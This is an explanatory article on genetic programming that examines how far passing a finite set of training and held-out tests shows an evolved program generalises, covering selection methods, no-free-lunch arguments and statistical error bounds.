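# Why passing a limited set of tests says little about whether an evolved program generalises

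## How programs are evolved and tested

Genetic programming (GP) produces computer programs automatically by variation and selection. The user supplies a list of test cases, each pairing an input with the output the program should give. A GP system keeps a population of candidate programs, selects those that do better on the tests, and alters them to make the next generation. Researchers first evolved small programs this way in the 1980s, and the American computer scientist John Koza gave the method its standard form in a 1992 book. Since then people have used it to fit formulas to data, design circuits and repair faulty software.

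A list of test cases is usually short, while the program may have to handle millions of inputs. Very many wrong programs produce the correct output for every case on such a list, so passing alone does not show that a program is right on any other input. Yet the programs that genetic programming (GP) finds are often right on inputs that were not used in the search. Judging how much a pass shows requires knowing how GP systems build, score and test their programs.

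### One generation

A standard exercise is the multiplexer, a Boolean function (its inputs and output are all 0 or 1) in which some input bits form an address that determines which of the other bits is the output. Koza (1991) already used it as a learning problem in *A Hierarchical Approach to Learning the Boolean Multiplexer Function*. The 6-input version has two address bits, a1 and a0, and four data bits, d0 to d3. The address bits form a binary number from 0 to 3. If a1 is 1 and a0 is 0, the address is 2, and the correct output is the value of d2. Six bits allow only 64 different inputs, so we can run a program on all of them and count exactly how many it gets wrong.

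The run begins with random programs. The user chooses the building blocks, here the six input bits and the operations AND, OR, NOT and IF. IF(x, y, z) gives y when x is 1 and z when x is 0. To build a program, the system picks an operation at random and fills each of its slots with another random operation or an input bit, until every branch ends in a bit. Most of these programs are useless. A better one might be IF(a0, d1, d0), which chooses correctly between d0 and d1 but ignores a1.

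The system then runs every program on the training tests, meaning the test cases used to select programs during the search. With four training tests, the scoring of IF(a0, d1, d0) might look like this:

| Test | a1 a0 | d0 d1 d2 d3 | Correct output | Program's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 (d0) | 1 | right |
| 2 | 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 (d1) | 0 | right |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 (d2) | 0 | wrong |
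| 4 | 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 (d3) | 1 | right |

The program gets three out of four right, but the last of these three is luck, because it outputs d1 where it should output d3 and the two bits happen to be equal. Over all 64 inputs, it is right on the 32 where a1 is 0 and, by the same kind of coincidence, on 16 of the other 32, for a total of 48.

Better-scoring programs are more likely to become parents, and the system makes new programs from them in two main ways. Crossover copies one parent, cuts out a random branch and puts in a branch taken from another parent. Suppose the other program in the cross is IF(a1, IF(a0, d3, d2), d0), which is right on 56 of the 64 inputs. If crossover replaces its final d0 with the whole of IF(a0, d1, d0), the child is

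IF(a1, IF(a0, d3, d2), IF(a0, d1, d0)),

and this is a correct multiplexer. Crossover is seldom so fortunate. Mutation replaces a random branch of a single parent with new random code, and it often does harm: changing d1 to NOT(d1) in IF(a0, d1, d0) takes the program from 48 correct outputs down to 32. Many systems use both operations, but some do without crossover. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, used mutation alone in PushGP, a GP system that evolves programs in a language called Push, with a population of 1,000 and a limit of 1,200 generations.

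The children form the next generation and the cycle repeats. It stops when some program passes every training test or the allotted generations run out.

### Scores and the choice of parents

On the multiplexer, a program's output on each test is either right or wrong. The system gives partial credit by counting correct outputs across many tests, but no single test shows how close a wrong output was. Other problems allow graded scores on each test. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, evolved circuits to multiply two 3-bit numbers. That problem also has six input bits and 64 possible inputs, but each output is six bits long, so the error on one test can be anything from 0 to 6.

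In *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, Helmuth and Spector (2015) mostly scored programs that print text by edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or change to turn the printed text into the correct text. For numbers, they used the absolute difference. The choice of score can determine whether the search finds a solution. One of their problems requires a program that prints a text with a fixed number of words on each line. PushGP never solved it with edit distance as the only score, but did once they added separate scores for the number of line breaks and the number of words per line.

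Graded scores help steer the search, but a program still passes a test only if its error is zero.

In tournament selection, long the most common way to choose parents from these scores, the system draws a few programs at random, adds up each one's error over all the training tests, and picks the one with the lowest total. Helmuth and Spector drew seven at a time. Because only the total matters, a program that is mediocre on every test can beat one that is excellent on a few and hopeless on the rest. A few tests can also dominate the total. When Helmuth, Spector and Matheson evolved programs to compute factorials, the correct outputs ranged from 1 to 3,628,800, so errors on the largest inputs could outweigh all the others.

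Lexicase selection considers tests one at a time instead of summing their results. For each parent it needs, the system shuffles the training tests into a random order and keeps only the programs with the best result on the first test. It repeats this on the remaining programs with each subsequent test until one program is left. If the tests run out first, it picks one of the remaining programs at random.

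The four tests in the table show how tournament and lexicase selection differ. In a population of only two programs, IF(a0, d1, d0) passes every test except test 3, and the one-bit program d2 passes only test 3. In a tournament between them, d2 always loses. Under lexicase selection, d2 wins whenever test 3 comes first in the shuffle, which happens a quarter of the time. Keeping d2 preserves the ability to pass the one test that the stronger program fails.

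Helmuth, Spector and Matheson recommend lexicase selection for what they call uncompromising problems, in which good results on some tests cannot make up for a bad result on another. Their examples include the multiplexer and most ordinary programming. In Helmuth and Spector's experiments, PushGP solved 22 of 29 problems with lexicase selection and 13 with tournament selection.

Running every program on every training test takes a lot of computation, so a popular variant uses only a random sample of the tests in each generation. In *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023) point out that such a sample can omit important tests for several generations while including redundant ones that the same programs pass. They instead pick tests that different programs pass. Selection is still an active research topic. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent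 Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Zhang (2026) had language models write the selection procedure and left the rest of the GP system unchanged.

### Programs and functions

The counting arguments about testing depend on distinguishing programs from functions. A function here is a complete table of inputs and outputs, and a program is code that computes one. IF(a0, d1, d0) and IF(NOT(a0), d0, d1) are different programs, but they compute the same function because they give the same output on all 64 inputs, so no test of outputs can distinguish them.

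An enormous number of programs can compute the same function. Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, studied a small system whose programs have three Boolean inputs, one output and exactly six instructions. Each instruction stores its result in one of two places, takes each of its two operands from any of five, and applies one of four operations. That gives 2 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 200 possible instructions, and 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³, possible programs. Three Boolean inputs have only eight combinations of values, and a function assigns one output bit to each combination, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. On average, about 250 billion programs compute each function.

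Writing functions as strings also makes errors easy to count. Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf score a program by the number of positions at which its string differs from the target's. In their example, the target function outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, so its string is 00000001. A program that always outputs 0 has the string 00000000 and an error of 1 out of 8. It would pass any set of training tests that omitted the case where all three inputs are 1.

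### Held-out tests and the standard of success

When the training tests include every possible input, a program that passes them all is correct. One example is the *Multiplexer 3-8 Problem* in the documentation of DEAP, a Python library for evolutionary computation. The problem has 3 address bits and 8 data bits, and a program's score is the number of correct outputs over all 2,048 inputs.

Most programming problems have far too many inputs to test them all, so the training tests are a sample, and a sample can mislead badly. The program OR(a1, NOT(a0)) passes all four tests in the table above, but it does not use the data bits and is right on exactly half of the full 64 inputs, no better than chance.

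Researchers therefore hold out some tests, which they do not use to produce or choose the program. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) follows a procedure that evolves programs until one passes all the training tests, then runs that program on a larger set of held-out tests. A program generalises if it gives correct outputs on inputs outside the training tests. In practice, most studies of this kind require it to pass every held-out test. A program overfits if it matches the training tests in a way that fails on other inputs, as OR(a1, NOT(a0)) does.

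Helmuth and Spector made this the usual standard for evolved programs with a suite of 29 problems from introductory programming courses, such as finding the median of three numbers or translating a sentence into pig Latin. A run succeeds only if its program has zero error on both the training tests and the held-out tests. For most problems they recommend 100 to 200 training tests, and usually ten times as many held-out tests. The tests combine hand-picked edge cases with randomly generated inputs, and the random ones change from run to run. Ten years later, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues applied the same rule to a newer suite of 25 problems, with 50 or 200 training tests and 2,000 held-out tests.

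Helmuth and Spector set a demanding requirement of zero error, though they concede that software written by people is often useful despite known bugs. They also accept that an approximate answer may be fine elsewhere in GP, such as in symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits numerical data. But their suite is meant to measure whether a system can write programs that map inputs to the correct outputs, so a program that is only approximately correct does not count as a success.

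Helmuth, Spector and Matheson make a similar judgement in their experiments on a program that counts the characters, words and lines in a file, since a program that mostly gets the counts right is not a useful word counter. Luke and Panait had argued that counting perfect solutions can mislead when such solutions are unlikely to turn up. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson agree, but only for problems where a small error is acceptable.

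The held-out tests are also only a sample, so what they show depends on how they were chosen. The word counter's 242 training tests were 220 random strings and 22 prescribed edge cases, such as very short and very long files. The 550 held-out tests were all random strings of at most 100 characters. A program that passes them has done well on random strings of that length, but this is weaker evidence that it would handle longer files or ordinary English text.

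### Three questions about passing

Arguments about testing often confuse three probabilities that can differ by orders of magnitude: that a random program passes the tests, that a program that has passed is correct on every input, and that this program is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution, which is its error rate.

Imagine a generator that writes a million random programs. Suppose 100 of them pass the training tests, and 20 of those are correct everywhere. The chance of passing is 1 in 10,000, which sounds as though the tests are hard to satisfy by accident. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a program which has passed is almost certainly right. Every correct program passes, so the chance that a passing program is correct is

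P(correct | pass) = P(correct) / P(pass),

which here is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Now make correct programs ten times rarer and leave the 80 wrong ones that pass as they are. The chance of passing hardly moves, from 100 in a million to 82, while the chance that a passing program is correct falls to 2 in 82, about 2.4%. How hard the tests are to pass settles very little until one also knows how common correct programs are. The same arithmetic applies to evolved programs, except that the proportions are then those among the programs the search produces, and selection may have changed them a great deal.

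The chance that a program is correct on every input does not determine its error rate either. Those 80 wrong programs might fail on half of all inputs or on one in a million. The error rate also depends on which inputs the program receives in use. If all 64 inputs to the multiplexer are equally likely, IF(a0, d1, d0) has an error rate of 25%. If a1 is always 0, its error rate is zero, even though the program would still be wrong on the same 16 inputs.

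Experimenters usually report the generalisation rate, which is the share of programs passing all training tests that also pass all held-out tests. They use it to estimate the chance that a program that passes the training tests is correct. It can overestimate that chance, because a program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 will still pass 1,000 random held-out tests about nine times in ten.

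## How many different functions pass a finite set of tests

For Boolean problems we can count exactly how many functions agree with a list of tests. With n input bits there are 2^n different inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Each test fixes the output for one input, and k tests on different inputs leave 2^n − k outputs free. The number of functions that pass is therefore

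2^(2^n − k),

and exactly one of them is correct on every input.

The 6-input multiplexer has 64 possible input combinations, so there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible functions. With 32 training tests, covering half of the combinations, 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 functions pass. Each additional test halves that number, so 63 tests still leave two functions, one of which is wrong.

Most of the 4.3 billion functions do badly on the 32 untested inputs. On each of these inputs, half the functions output 0 and half output 1, so the average function gets 16 right, which is no better than guessing. The scores follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 32 coin tosses. One function gets all 32 right and one gets all 32 wrong. Only 41,449 functions, about one in 100,000, get 28 or more right.

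Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it reeks. These features define eight kinds of bowl. Once the taster has tried six kinds, the last two could turn out in four ways. Any prediction for those two is completely right in one of the four, half right in two and completely wrong in one.

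In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) fixed the outputs for 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a seven-bit problem, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit. Functions picked at random from these did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. If each output can take C values instead of two, u untested inputs allow C^u passing functions, and their average accuracy on those inputs is 1/C.

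Tests cover a much smaller share of an ordinary program's possible inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, so 200 tests cover about one in 10^17. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan warn in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* that passing a set of tests guarantees little or nothing about a program's behaviour on other inputs. One of their examples is a program that should return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The first three tests they list are the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 3), with correct answers 0, 1 and 4. A program that always returns x passes all three.

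A failed test, by contrast, proves that a program is wrong. Błądek and colleagues pass candidate programs to a solver, software that looks for an input on which a program breaks its specification, and add the inputs it finds to the training tests. When a program returned the smaller of two numbers instead of the larger, the solver found that it failed on x = −1, y = 0. That test would also eliminate the program that returns x.

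### When every function is equally likely

The count above fixes the target function and averages over all the functions that pass. The computer scientist David Wolpert instead fixed the learning method and averaged over targets. Suppose GP or any other method is given 32 of the 64 cases and returns a program that outputs 1 on some untested input. The target could be any of the 4.3 billion functions that agree with the tests, and half of them also output 1 on that input. If all are equally likely, the program has an even chance of being right there, whichever method produced it.

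This is the core of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Wolpert set out in full in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Averaged over all possible targets, every learning method has the same error on inputs outside its training set. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, testing each method on data held back from its training and keeping the one with the lowest error. Wolpert showed that keeping the one with the highest error works just as well on average. By the same reasoning, a GP system that rewarded programs for failing the training tests would do as well on untested inputs as one that rewarded them for passing.

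All of this assumes that every function is equally likely to be the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it makes each unseen case a fair coin flip no matter how many cases have been seen. They trace this point to George Boole, who in 1854 imagined a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white. Someone who assumes this will learn nothing about the next ball from those already drawn.

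Real problems tend to have much shorter descriptions than functions picked at random. The multiplexer expression IF(a1, IF(a0, d3, d2), IF(a0, d1, d0)) consists of ten symbols, chosen from an alphabet of ten (six input bits and four operations). There are only about 11 billion strings of ten or fewer such symbols, so fewer than one in a billion of the 2^64 functions can have an expression that short. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested whether the labels in real datasets can also be described briefly. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in tables of data and collections of images, then used the networks to compress the labels. The labels in most of the datasets compressed substantially, even after counting the space needed to store the network, whereas randomly drawn labels would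 almost never do so.

This does not by itself refute the theorem. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he uses the equal-probability assumption as a tool for proofs and does not advocate it. How well a method does depends on how closely its preferences match the problems people give it, and showing that those problems are regular does not show that a particular method favours the right regularities. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify any link between fitting a training set and being right outside it.

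Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that a method that works only from data must prefer some functions to others before it sees any data, a point that goes back at least to Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). But they do not accept that all methods are therefore equally good. They argue that the equal-probability assumption needs as much justification as any other, and that Wolpert has not justified it.

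Besides picking functions at random, Mingard and colleagues trained neural networks on the same 64 cases until the networks got every one right. When the target was simple, networks with a strong bias toward simple functions did far better than chance on the other 64 cases, and networks with a weaker bias did noticeably worse than those. On very complex targets, both did badly. The number of functions that fit was 2^64 throughout, so nobody could have predicted any of these differences from the count alone.

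There is also a no-free-lunch theorem for search, which concerns how quickly a method finds a good candidate, not how well that candidate predicts unseen cases. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search methods perform equally well on average only if every problem in a class is equally likely and shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the class. They say classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet the second condition. In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) considered testing the theorem on the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs but decided against it. GP, hill climbing and random search were already known to differ in average performance on those 256 targets. But there are 9^256 ways to give each of 256 candidates a score from 0 to 8, so the 256 targets are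 a tiny and unusual selection of the possible problems.

### Passing by luck

A search tries many candidates, and some may pass by luck. In the simplest model, a candidate answers each test by coin flip, so it passes k binary tests with probability 2^−k. Of a million such candidates, about 977 pass 10 tests and about one passes 20. Searching a thousand times more candidates requires only about ten more tests to keep the number of lucky passes near one.

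By this measure, commonly used training sets look large enough. The PushGP runs of Hernandez, Saini and colleagues could produce up to 1.2 million candidates. If every candidate had guessed its outputs at random, about one would be expected to pass 20 binary tests. With 50 such tests, the size of the smaller of their two training sets, the expected number falls to about one billionth.

Lucky passes are rare even though 4.3 billion functions pass 32 tests, because those functions make up only 2^−32 of the 1.8 × 10^19 functions of six bits. A candidate that does pass by chance is very unlikely to be the correct function.

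Most outputs in ordinary programming have more than two possible values, so a candidate is even less likely to pass by luck. If candidates pick evenly among 1,000 possible answers, one test rules out about as many of them as ten binary tests, and only about one in a million passes two tests. In practice, programs do not pick evenly. For example, if the task is to find the median of three random, all different numbers, a program that always returns the first number is right a third of the time, however large the range of numbers is. It passes ten such tests with probability 3^−10, or about 17 times in a million.

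A program is much more likely to pass by luck when most of the correct outputs are the same. Suppose the correct output is 0 on 90% of inputs. A program that always outputs 0 passes 20 randomly chosen tests about 12% of the time, while one that guesses 0 or 1 with equal probability passes about one time in a million. Programs with constant output are not rare. When Langdon and Poli generated random six-input programs from AND, OR, NAND and NOR, 18.6% of them gave the same output on every input. If the target outputs 1 only when all six inputs are 1, a program that always outputs 0 passes 63 of the 64 possible tests.

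The 2^−k figure also assumes that passing one test makes a program no more likely to pass the next. Suppose 20 tests fall into five groups of four, and any program that passes one test in a group passes the other three. The chance of passing all 20 is then 2^−5, so about 31,000 in a million candidates pass instead of about one.

Correlation between tests can also make a program less likely to pass them all. Langdon and Poli also scored their random programs on even parity, where the correct output is 1 when an even number of the input bits are 1. About 90% of the programs were right on exactly 32 of the 64 inputs, whereas coin-flippers would be right on exactly 32 only about 10% of the time. A program with 32 correct outputs has a 50% chance of passing a single random test, the same as a coin-flipper. But each pass uses up one of its 32 correct outputs, which makes passing the next test less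 likely. It can't pass more than 32 different tests, and it passes ten different random tests with probability 0.00043, less than half the coin-flip figure.

In an evolutionary search, the candidates depend on the tests, because most are altered copies of programs that already did well on them. If a parent passes 18 of 20 binary tests, and its child keeps those 18 answers and guesses the other two at random, the child has a one in four chance of passing all 20. How many functions a test can exclude also depends on whether the test changes. Half of all functions pass a single fixed binary test, yet Langdon (2011), in *Minimising Testing in Genetic Programming*, evolved general solutions with as little as one training case at a time, because that case was dynamic.

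### From passing to being correct

Lucky passes matter only in comparison with correct programs. Let p be the share of correct programs among all those a search generates, and let all the others flip coins. The formula P(correct) / P(pass), a case of Bayes' rule, then becomes

P(correct | pass k tests) = p / (p + (1 − p) × 2^−k).

Suppose p is one in a billion. This is plausible for a small problem, since a generator that chose ten symbols at random would write the multiplexer expression above once in 10 billion tries. Out of a billion programs, one is correct and, with 20 tests, about 954 wrong ones also pass, so a program that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being correct. With 40 tests, the expected number of wrong programs that pass is about 0.0009, and the chance that a passing program is correct rises to 99.9%.

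The change is abrupt because each test doubles the odds in favour of the correct program. The odds start at a billion to one against it. Thirty tests make them about even, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, and ten more raise them to about a thousand to one in favour.

Now apply the same rule under the assumption that all 2^64 functions of six bits are equally likely. The correct function starts with a probability of 2^−64, and after k different tests its probability is 2^−(64−k). The two assumptions give very different results:

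| Tests passed | Chance of being correct if one program in a billion is correct and the rest flip coins | Chance of being correct if all functions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | 1 in 18 million billion |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1 in 18 thousand billion |
| 30 | 52% | 1 in 17 billion |
| 40 | 99.9% | 1 in 17 million |
| 63 | almost 100% | 1 in 2 |

The slow rise in the last column, the chance of being correct everywhere, happens only because fewer untested inputs remain. The program still has an even chance of being right on each untested input, even after passing tests on 63 of the 64.

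### Why the two calculations disagree

The disagreement comes from the starting probability of the correct function. Wrong programs fare the same on the tests either way, since a function picked uniformly at random from all 2^64 passes k different tests with probability 2^−k, just as a coin-flipper does. If the correct function starts with a probability of one in a billion, which is about 18 billion times 2^−64, it becomes more likely than all its rivals combined after about 30 tests. If it starts at 2^−64, it is never more likely than any other function that passes, including the one that differs from it on a single untested input.

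Mingard and colleagues explain that a function has a likelihood of 1 if it gives the right output on every training case, and 0 otherwise. Tests that two functions both pass, however many there are, therefore leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If one function is more probable than the other, the difference must come from how often the search produces each.

The 99.9% figure therefore depends on the wrong programs' answers being as random as coin flips. Suppose the search is as likely to produce one particular wrong function that agrees with all 40 tests as it is to produce the correct one. The chance that a passing program is correct then drops to just under 50%, and it stays there until someone adds a test on which the two functions differ.

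Near misses have a similar effect. Suppose that for every correct program the search also produces ten that are each wrong on just one of the 64 inputs. Forty different tests chosen at random have a 24 in 64 chance of leaving out the input a given program gets wrong, so on average 3.75 of the ten pass. A passing program then has only about a 21% chance of being correct, even though the 40 tests have eliminated almost all the coin-flippers. A near miss that passes is still right on 63 of 64 inputs, which may be good enough, and tests can put a limit on a program's error rate even when they cannot show that it is fully correct.

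Lookup programs are a more serious problem. A program that stores the right answers to the training tests and outputs 0 everywhere else will pass however many tests there are, so the factor of 2^−k does not apply to it. It needs more code for each test it stores, while the correct program stays the same length. Whether that makes it rare enough to ignore depends on the programming language and on how the search builds and selects programs.

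## Statistical guarantees from training tests and from independent tests

The chance that a passing program is correct depends on what other programs the search tends to produce, which usually nobody knows. A weaker guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge is an upper limit on the program's error rate, calculated only from the number of tests passed and the number of programs the search could have returned. The limit holds even if the search produces many programs that are almost correct, but it becomes useless once programs are long enough to store the answers to their tests.

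### One program, fixed in advance

Take a program that someone wrote before seeing any of the tests, and let e be its error rate. Draw one input at random from the stated distribution. The program gets it right with probability 1 − e. Now draw a second input without regard to the first. The program is again right with probability 1 − e, so it passes both tests with probability (1 − e)². After k independent draws, the probability that it has passed every test is

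(1 − e)^k.

A program with a 1% error rate passes all of 100 tests about 37% of the time, all of 300 tests about 5% of the time, and all of 1,000 tests about once in 23,000 tries.

To turn this into a guarantee, choose a small risk d of being misled, such as 5%, and rule out every error rate at which the program would have passed with probability d or less. Since (1 − e)^k is never larger than exp(−ek), the probability of passing is at most d whenever

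k ≥ ln(1/d) / e.

When d = 5%, ln(1/d) is about 3, so passing k tests rules out error rates above about 3/k, which is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000.

The resulting "95% confidence" describes the procedure, not the particular program. If a program's error rate is above 3/k, it will pass at most 5% of test sets. This does not mean that a program that has passed has a 95% chance of having an error rate below the limit. Suppose a search produced only programs with a 4% error rate. About 1.7% of them would pass 100 tests, and all of those would still be above the 3% limit.

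### A program chosen because it passed

A GP system tests many programs before choosing one, so bad programs get many chances to pass by luck. If a run produces 1,000 programs, each with a 10% error rate, about five will pass all 50 tests. The system may return one of these, even though the rule for a single program would put its error rate at no more than 6%.

The remedy is to count every program that the search could have returned. Call this set H and the number of programs in it |H|. The argument has three steps:

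1. Any one program in H with an error rate of e or more passes k independent tests with probability at most exp(−ek).
2. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. There are at most |H| bad programs, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |H| × exp(−ek).
3. This is no more than d if

k ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published this bound in 1987. It covers all the bad programs at once, so it holds however the search chooses among the programs that pass. It also holds when the programs are related, because the sum in step 2 is an upper limit even if most candidates are altered copies of each other. But H has to be fixed before anyone draws the tests. When H contains a single program, ln|H| is zero and the bound reduces to the formula for one program.

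The bound is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If H contains all 2^64 functions of six bits, then ln|H| is about 44, and a 5% guarantee takes about 950 random tests. By then the tests have almost certainly included all 64 inputs, leaving no untested inputs for the guarantee to cover. A smaller H needs fewer tests, so the guarantee can extend to untested inputs. This does not require assuming that the target is simple, because if the target had no regularity that a program in H could capture, almost certainly no program in H would pass the tests.

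### Replace Space with Newline

In one problem from Helmuth and Spector's suite, the program receives a string of up to 20 characters. It must print the string with each space replaced by a newline and return the number of non-space characters. They gave PushGP 135 instructions for this problem, and the smallest solution they found uses nine. They recommend 100 training tests and 1,000 held-out tests.

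Ignoring brackets, there are 135^9, or about 1.5 × 10^19, sequences of nine instructions. Shorter programs add less than 1% to that number. The natural logarithm of 135^9 is 44.1, so with d = 5% the limit after 100 training tests is

(44.1 + 3.0) / 100 = 47%.

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| | One program, fresh tests | Any program of 9 instructions | Any program of 200 instructions |
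|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the error rate after 100 tests | 3% | 47% | none |
| Limit after 1,000 tests | 0.3% | 4.7% | 98% |
| Tests needed for a 5% limit | 60 | about 940 | about 19,700 |
| Tests needed for a 1% limit | 300 | about 4,700 | about 98,400 |

All figures are for 95% confidence. Using (1 − e)^k instead of the approximation exp(−ek) lowers the 47% to about 38% and the 940 tests to about 920.

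For programs of 200 instructions, the formula gives a limit of 984% after 100 tests, which rules nothing out. This length is realistic, since Helmuth and Spector capped program size at between 200 and 1,000 instructions, depending on the problem. With 100 tests and 135 instructions to choose from, the limit is below 100% only for programs of up to 19 instructions. It is too high to be useful for longer programs because it has to allow for lookup programs. Each extra instruction adds ln 135, or 4.9, to the top of the fraction, while each extra test adds only 1 to the bottom. So if a program needs at least one instruction for every answer it stores, adding training tests will never produce a guarantee that covers it.

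The 47% limit is slightly too low. Push programs can contain brackets, which increase the number of possible programs. The 135 instructions also include a random character and a random string, each counted once although it can take many values. And nobody knew before the runs that nine instructions would be enough. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give a version of the bound for programs of unknown length. It divides the risk d among all possible lengths, giving programs of length L a share of d/(2L²). For nine instructions, this raises the limit from 47% to 52%.

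In other respects the bound is too pessimistic, because it counts programs even though programs that compute the same function pass or fail together. In the small system of Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 6.4 × 10^13 programs compute only 256 functions of three bits. If all eight inputs are equally likely, any wrong program has an error rate of at least 12.5%. Ruling out every wrong program at 95% confidence then takes 279 random tests if we count programs, but only 69 if we count functions. For most programming languages nobody can count the functions, so the bound has to use the number of programs.

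A limit of 47% is also only the worst case for the error rate. Evolved programs pass held-out tests far more often than they would if their error rates were nearly that high.

The guarantee applies only to programs in H, no matter how well something outside H fits the same tests. Singhal and colleagues trained a neural network with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of a parity problem, in which the answer depends on ten unknown bits out of 100. A short program that fitted all those examples would be at least 99.5% accurate, with a one in 10 billion risk that this guarantee fails. The network also fitted all of them, but it was right on only 50.7% of new examples.

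### What makes held-out tests independent

A program that passes 1,000 held-out tests has an error rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, regardless of its length or how many candidates the search tried. This holds only if the program was final before anyone saw its results on those tests, and if the inputs are independent draws from the distribution the program will face in use.

PushGP experiments are designed so that the program is final before held-out testing, since only a program that has passed every training test is run on the held-out set. In *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, an automatic procedure also shortens the program before the held-out tests. The order matters because shortening can change what a program does on new inputs. If the experimenters shortened programs in several ways and kept whichever version passed the held-out tests, those tests would have helped to choose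 the program.

**Choosing among runs.** The same problem arises when someone makes 100 runs and keeps a program because it passed its held-out tests. If all 100 programs have an error rate of 0.5%, each has a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and there is about a 49% chance that at least one passes. To allow for the choice, H must contain all 100 programs. Since ln 100 is 4.6, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.76%. The correction is still needed if every run gets a new held-out set, because each bad program still has its own chance of passing by luck. Reporting how many of the 100 runs passed avoids this problem because no program is selected.

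The cost is higher when the chosen program has made some errors. Singhal and colleagues had a language model write up to five programs from 100 training examples and kept the one with the fewest errors on 100 further examples. They proved that, with k candidates and m such examples, the chosen program's error rate exceeds that of a good candidate by at most

2 × √(ln(4k/d) / (2m)).

With their five candidates, 100 examples and d = 5%, this comes to 35 percentage points. A hundred times as many candidates would raise it only to 46 points. If the chosen program had made no errors on the 100 examples, the simpler bound for five programs would give a limit of 4.6%. To report accuracy, they measured it on 10,000 separate examples rather than relying on either figure.

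A developer may run a program on the held-out tests, see it fail, change the GP settings and try again. If the developer learns only that each program failed and stops at the first pass, r attempts weaken the guarantee no more than choosing among r programs would. Once the developer knows which inputs failed, they can build the next program around those inputs. The held-out tests have then become training tests, and the bound must again include the full ln|H| term.

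The safe course is to move failed tests to the training set and draw new ones. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) describes a system that does this while building small automata to imitate a black-box model. The system accepts a candidate that disagrees with the model on few enough random inputs, and otherwise uses the disagreements to build the next candidate. The number of inputs it needs, ln(1/d)/(2g²), does not depend on the number of possible automata. Here d is the risk allowed in one round of checking, and g is the margin by which the true rate of disagreement may exceed the tolerated rate. Tolerating some errors means that more inputs are needed. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 600 inputs, whereas 60 inputs without an error are enough to show that the error rate is below 5%. The guarantee covers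 only one round, so ten rounds with fresh inputs and a 5% risk each could add up to a risk of 50%.

The 0.3% limit on the error rate for Replace Space with Newline applies only to strings like those in the held-out tests, which have at most 20 characters. A different limit can hold for other input distributions. If every input is at most c times as likely in use as it was in testing, the error rate in use is at most c times 0.3%. This bound does not apply if the program receives inputs that could not have appeared in testing, such as longer strings, because then no such c exists.

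The training and held-out tests in GP experiments often come from different distributions. Hernandez and colleagues filled their training sets with hand-picked edge cases first and added random cases only if there was room. For a problem with 50 or more edge cases, the smaller training set could contain only edge cases. The held-out tests were all random. The bound for training tests does not apply to such a training set, because it assumes that training and held-out tests come from the same distribution. The limit from the held-out tests still holds, but it gives little information about how a program handles edge cases.

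**Rare inputs.** A random sample is likely to miss an input that seldom occurs. For example, a program might classify triangles by the lengths of their sides. If each side is a random whole number from 1 to 10, one triangle in 100 is equilateral, and 199 tests have an 86% chance of including at least one. If the sides range from 1 to 100, one in 10,000 is equilateral, and the chance drops to 2%. A program that misclassifies every equilateral triangle but no others then has an error rate of 0.01%. It can satisfy any of the limits in the table and still be useless to someone who needs equilateral triangles classified correctly.

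Hand-picked edge cases deal with this but are not random draws. Helmuth and Spector (2015) explain in *Detailed Problem Descriptions for General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* that they take the edge cases for the training and held-out sets from the same lists. They avoid repeats within each set but not between them, so a held-out test can be one that the program has already passed in training, and such a test cannot expose an error. The effect on the limit is usually small. If 50 of the 1,000 held-out tests were repeats, the other 950 would still give a limit of 0.32%.

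### Asking for tests until a guarantee holds

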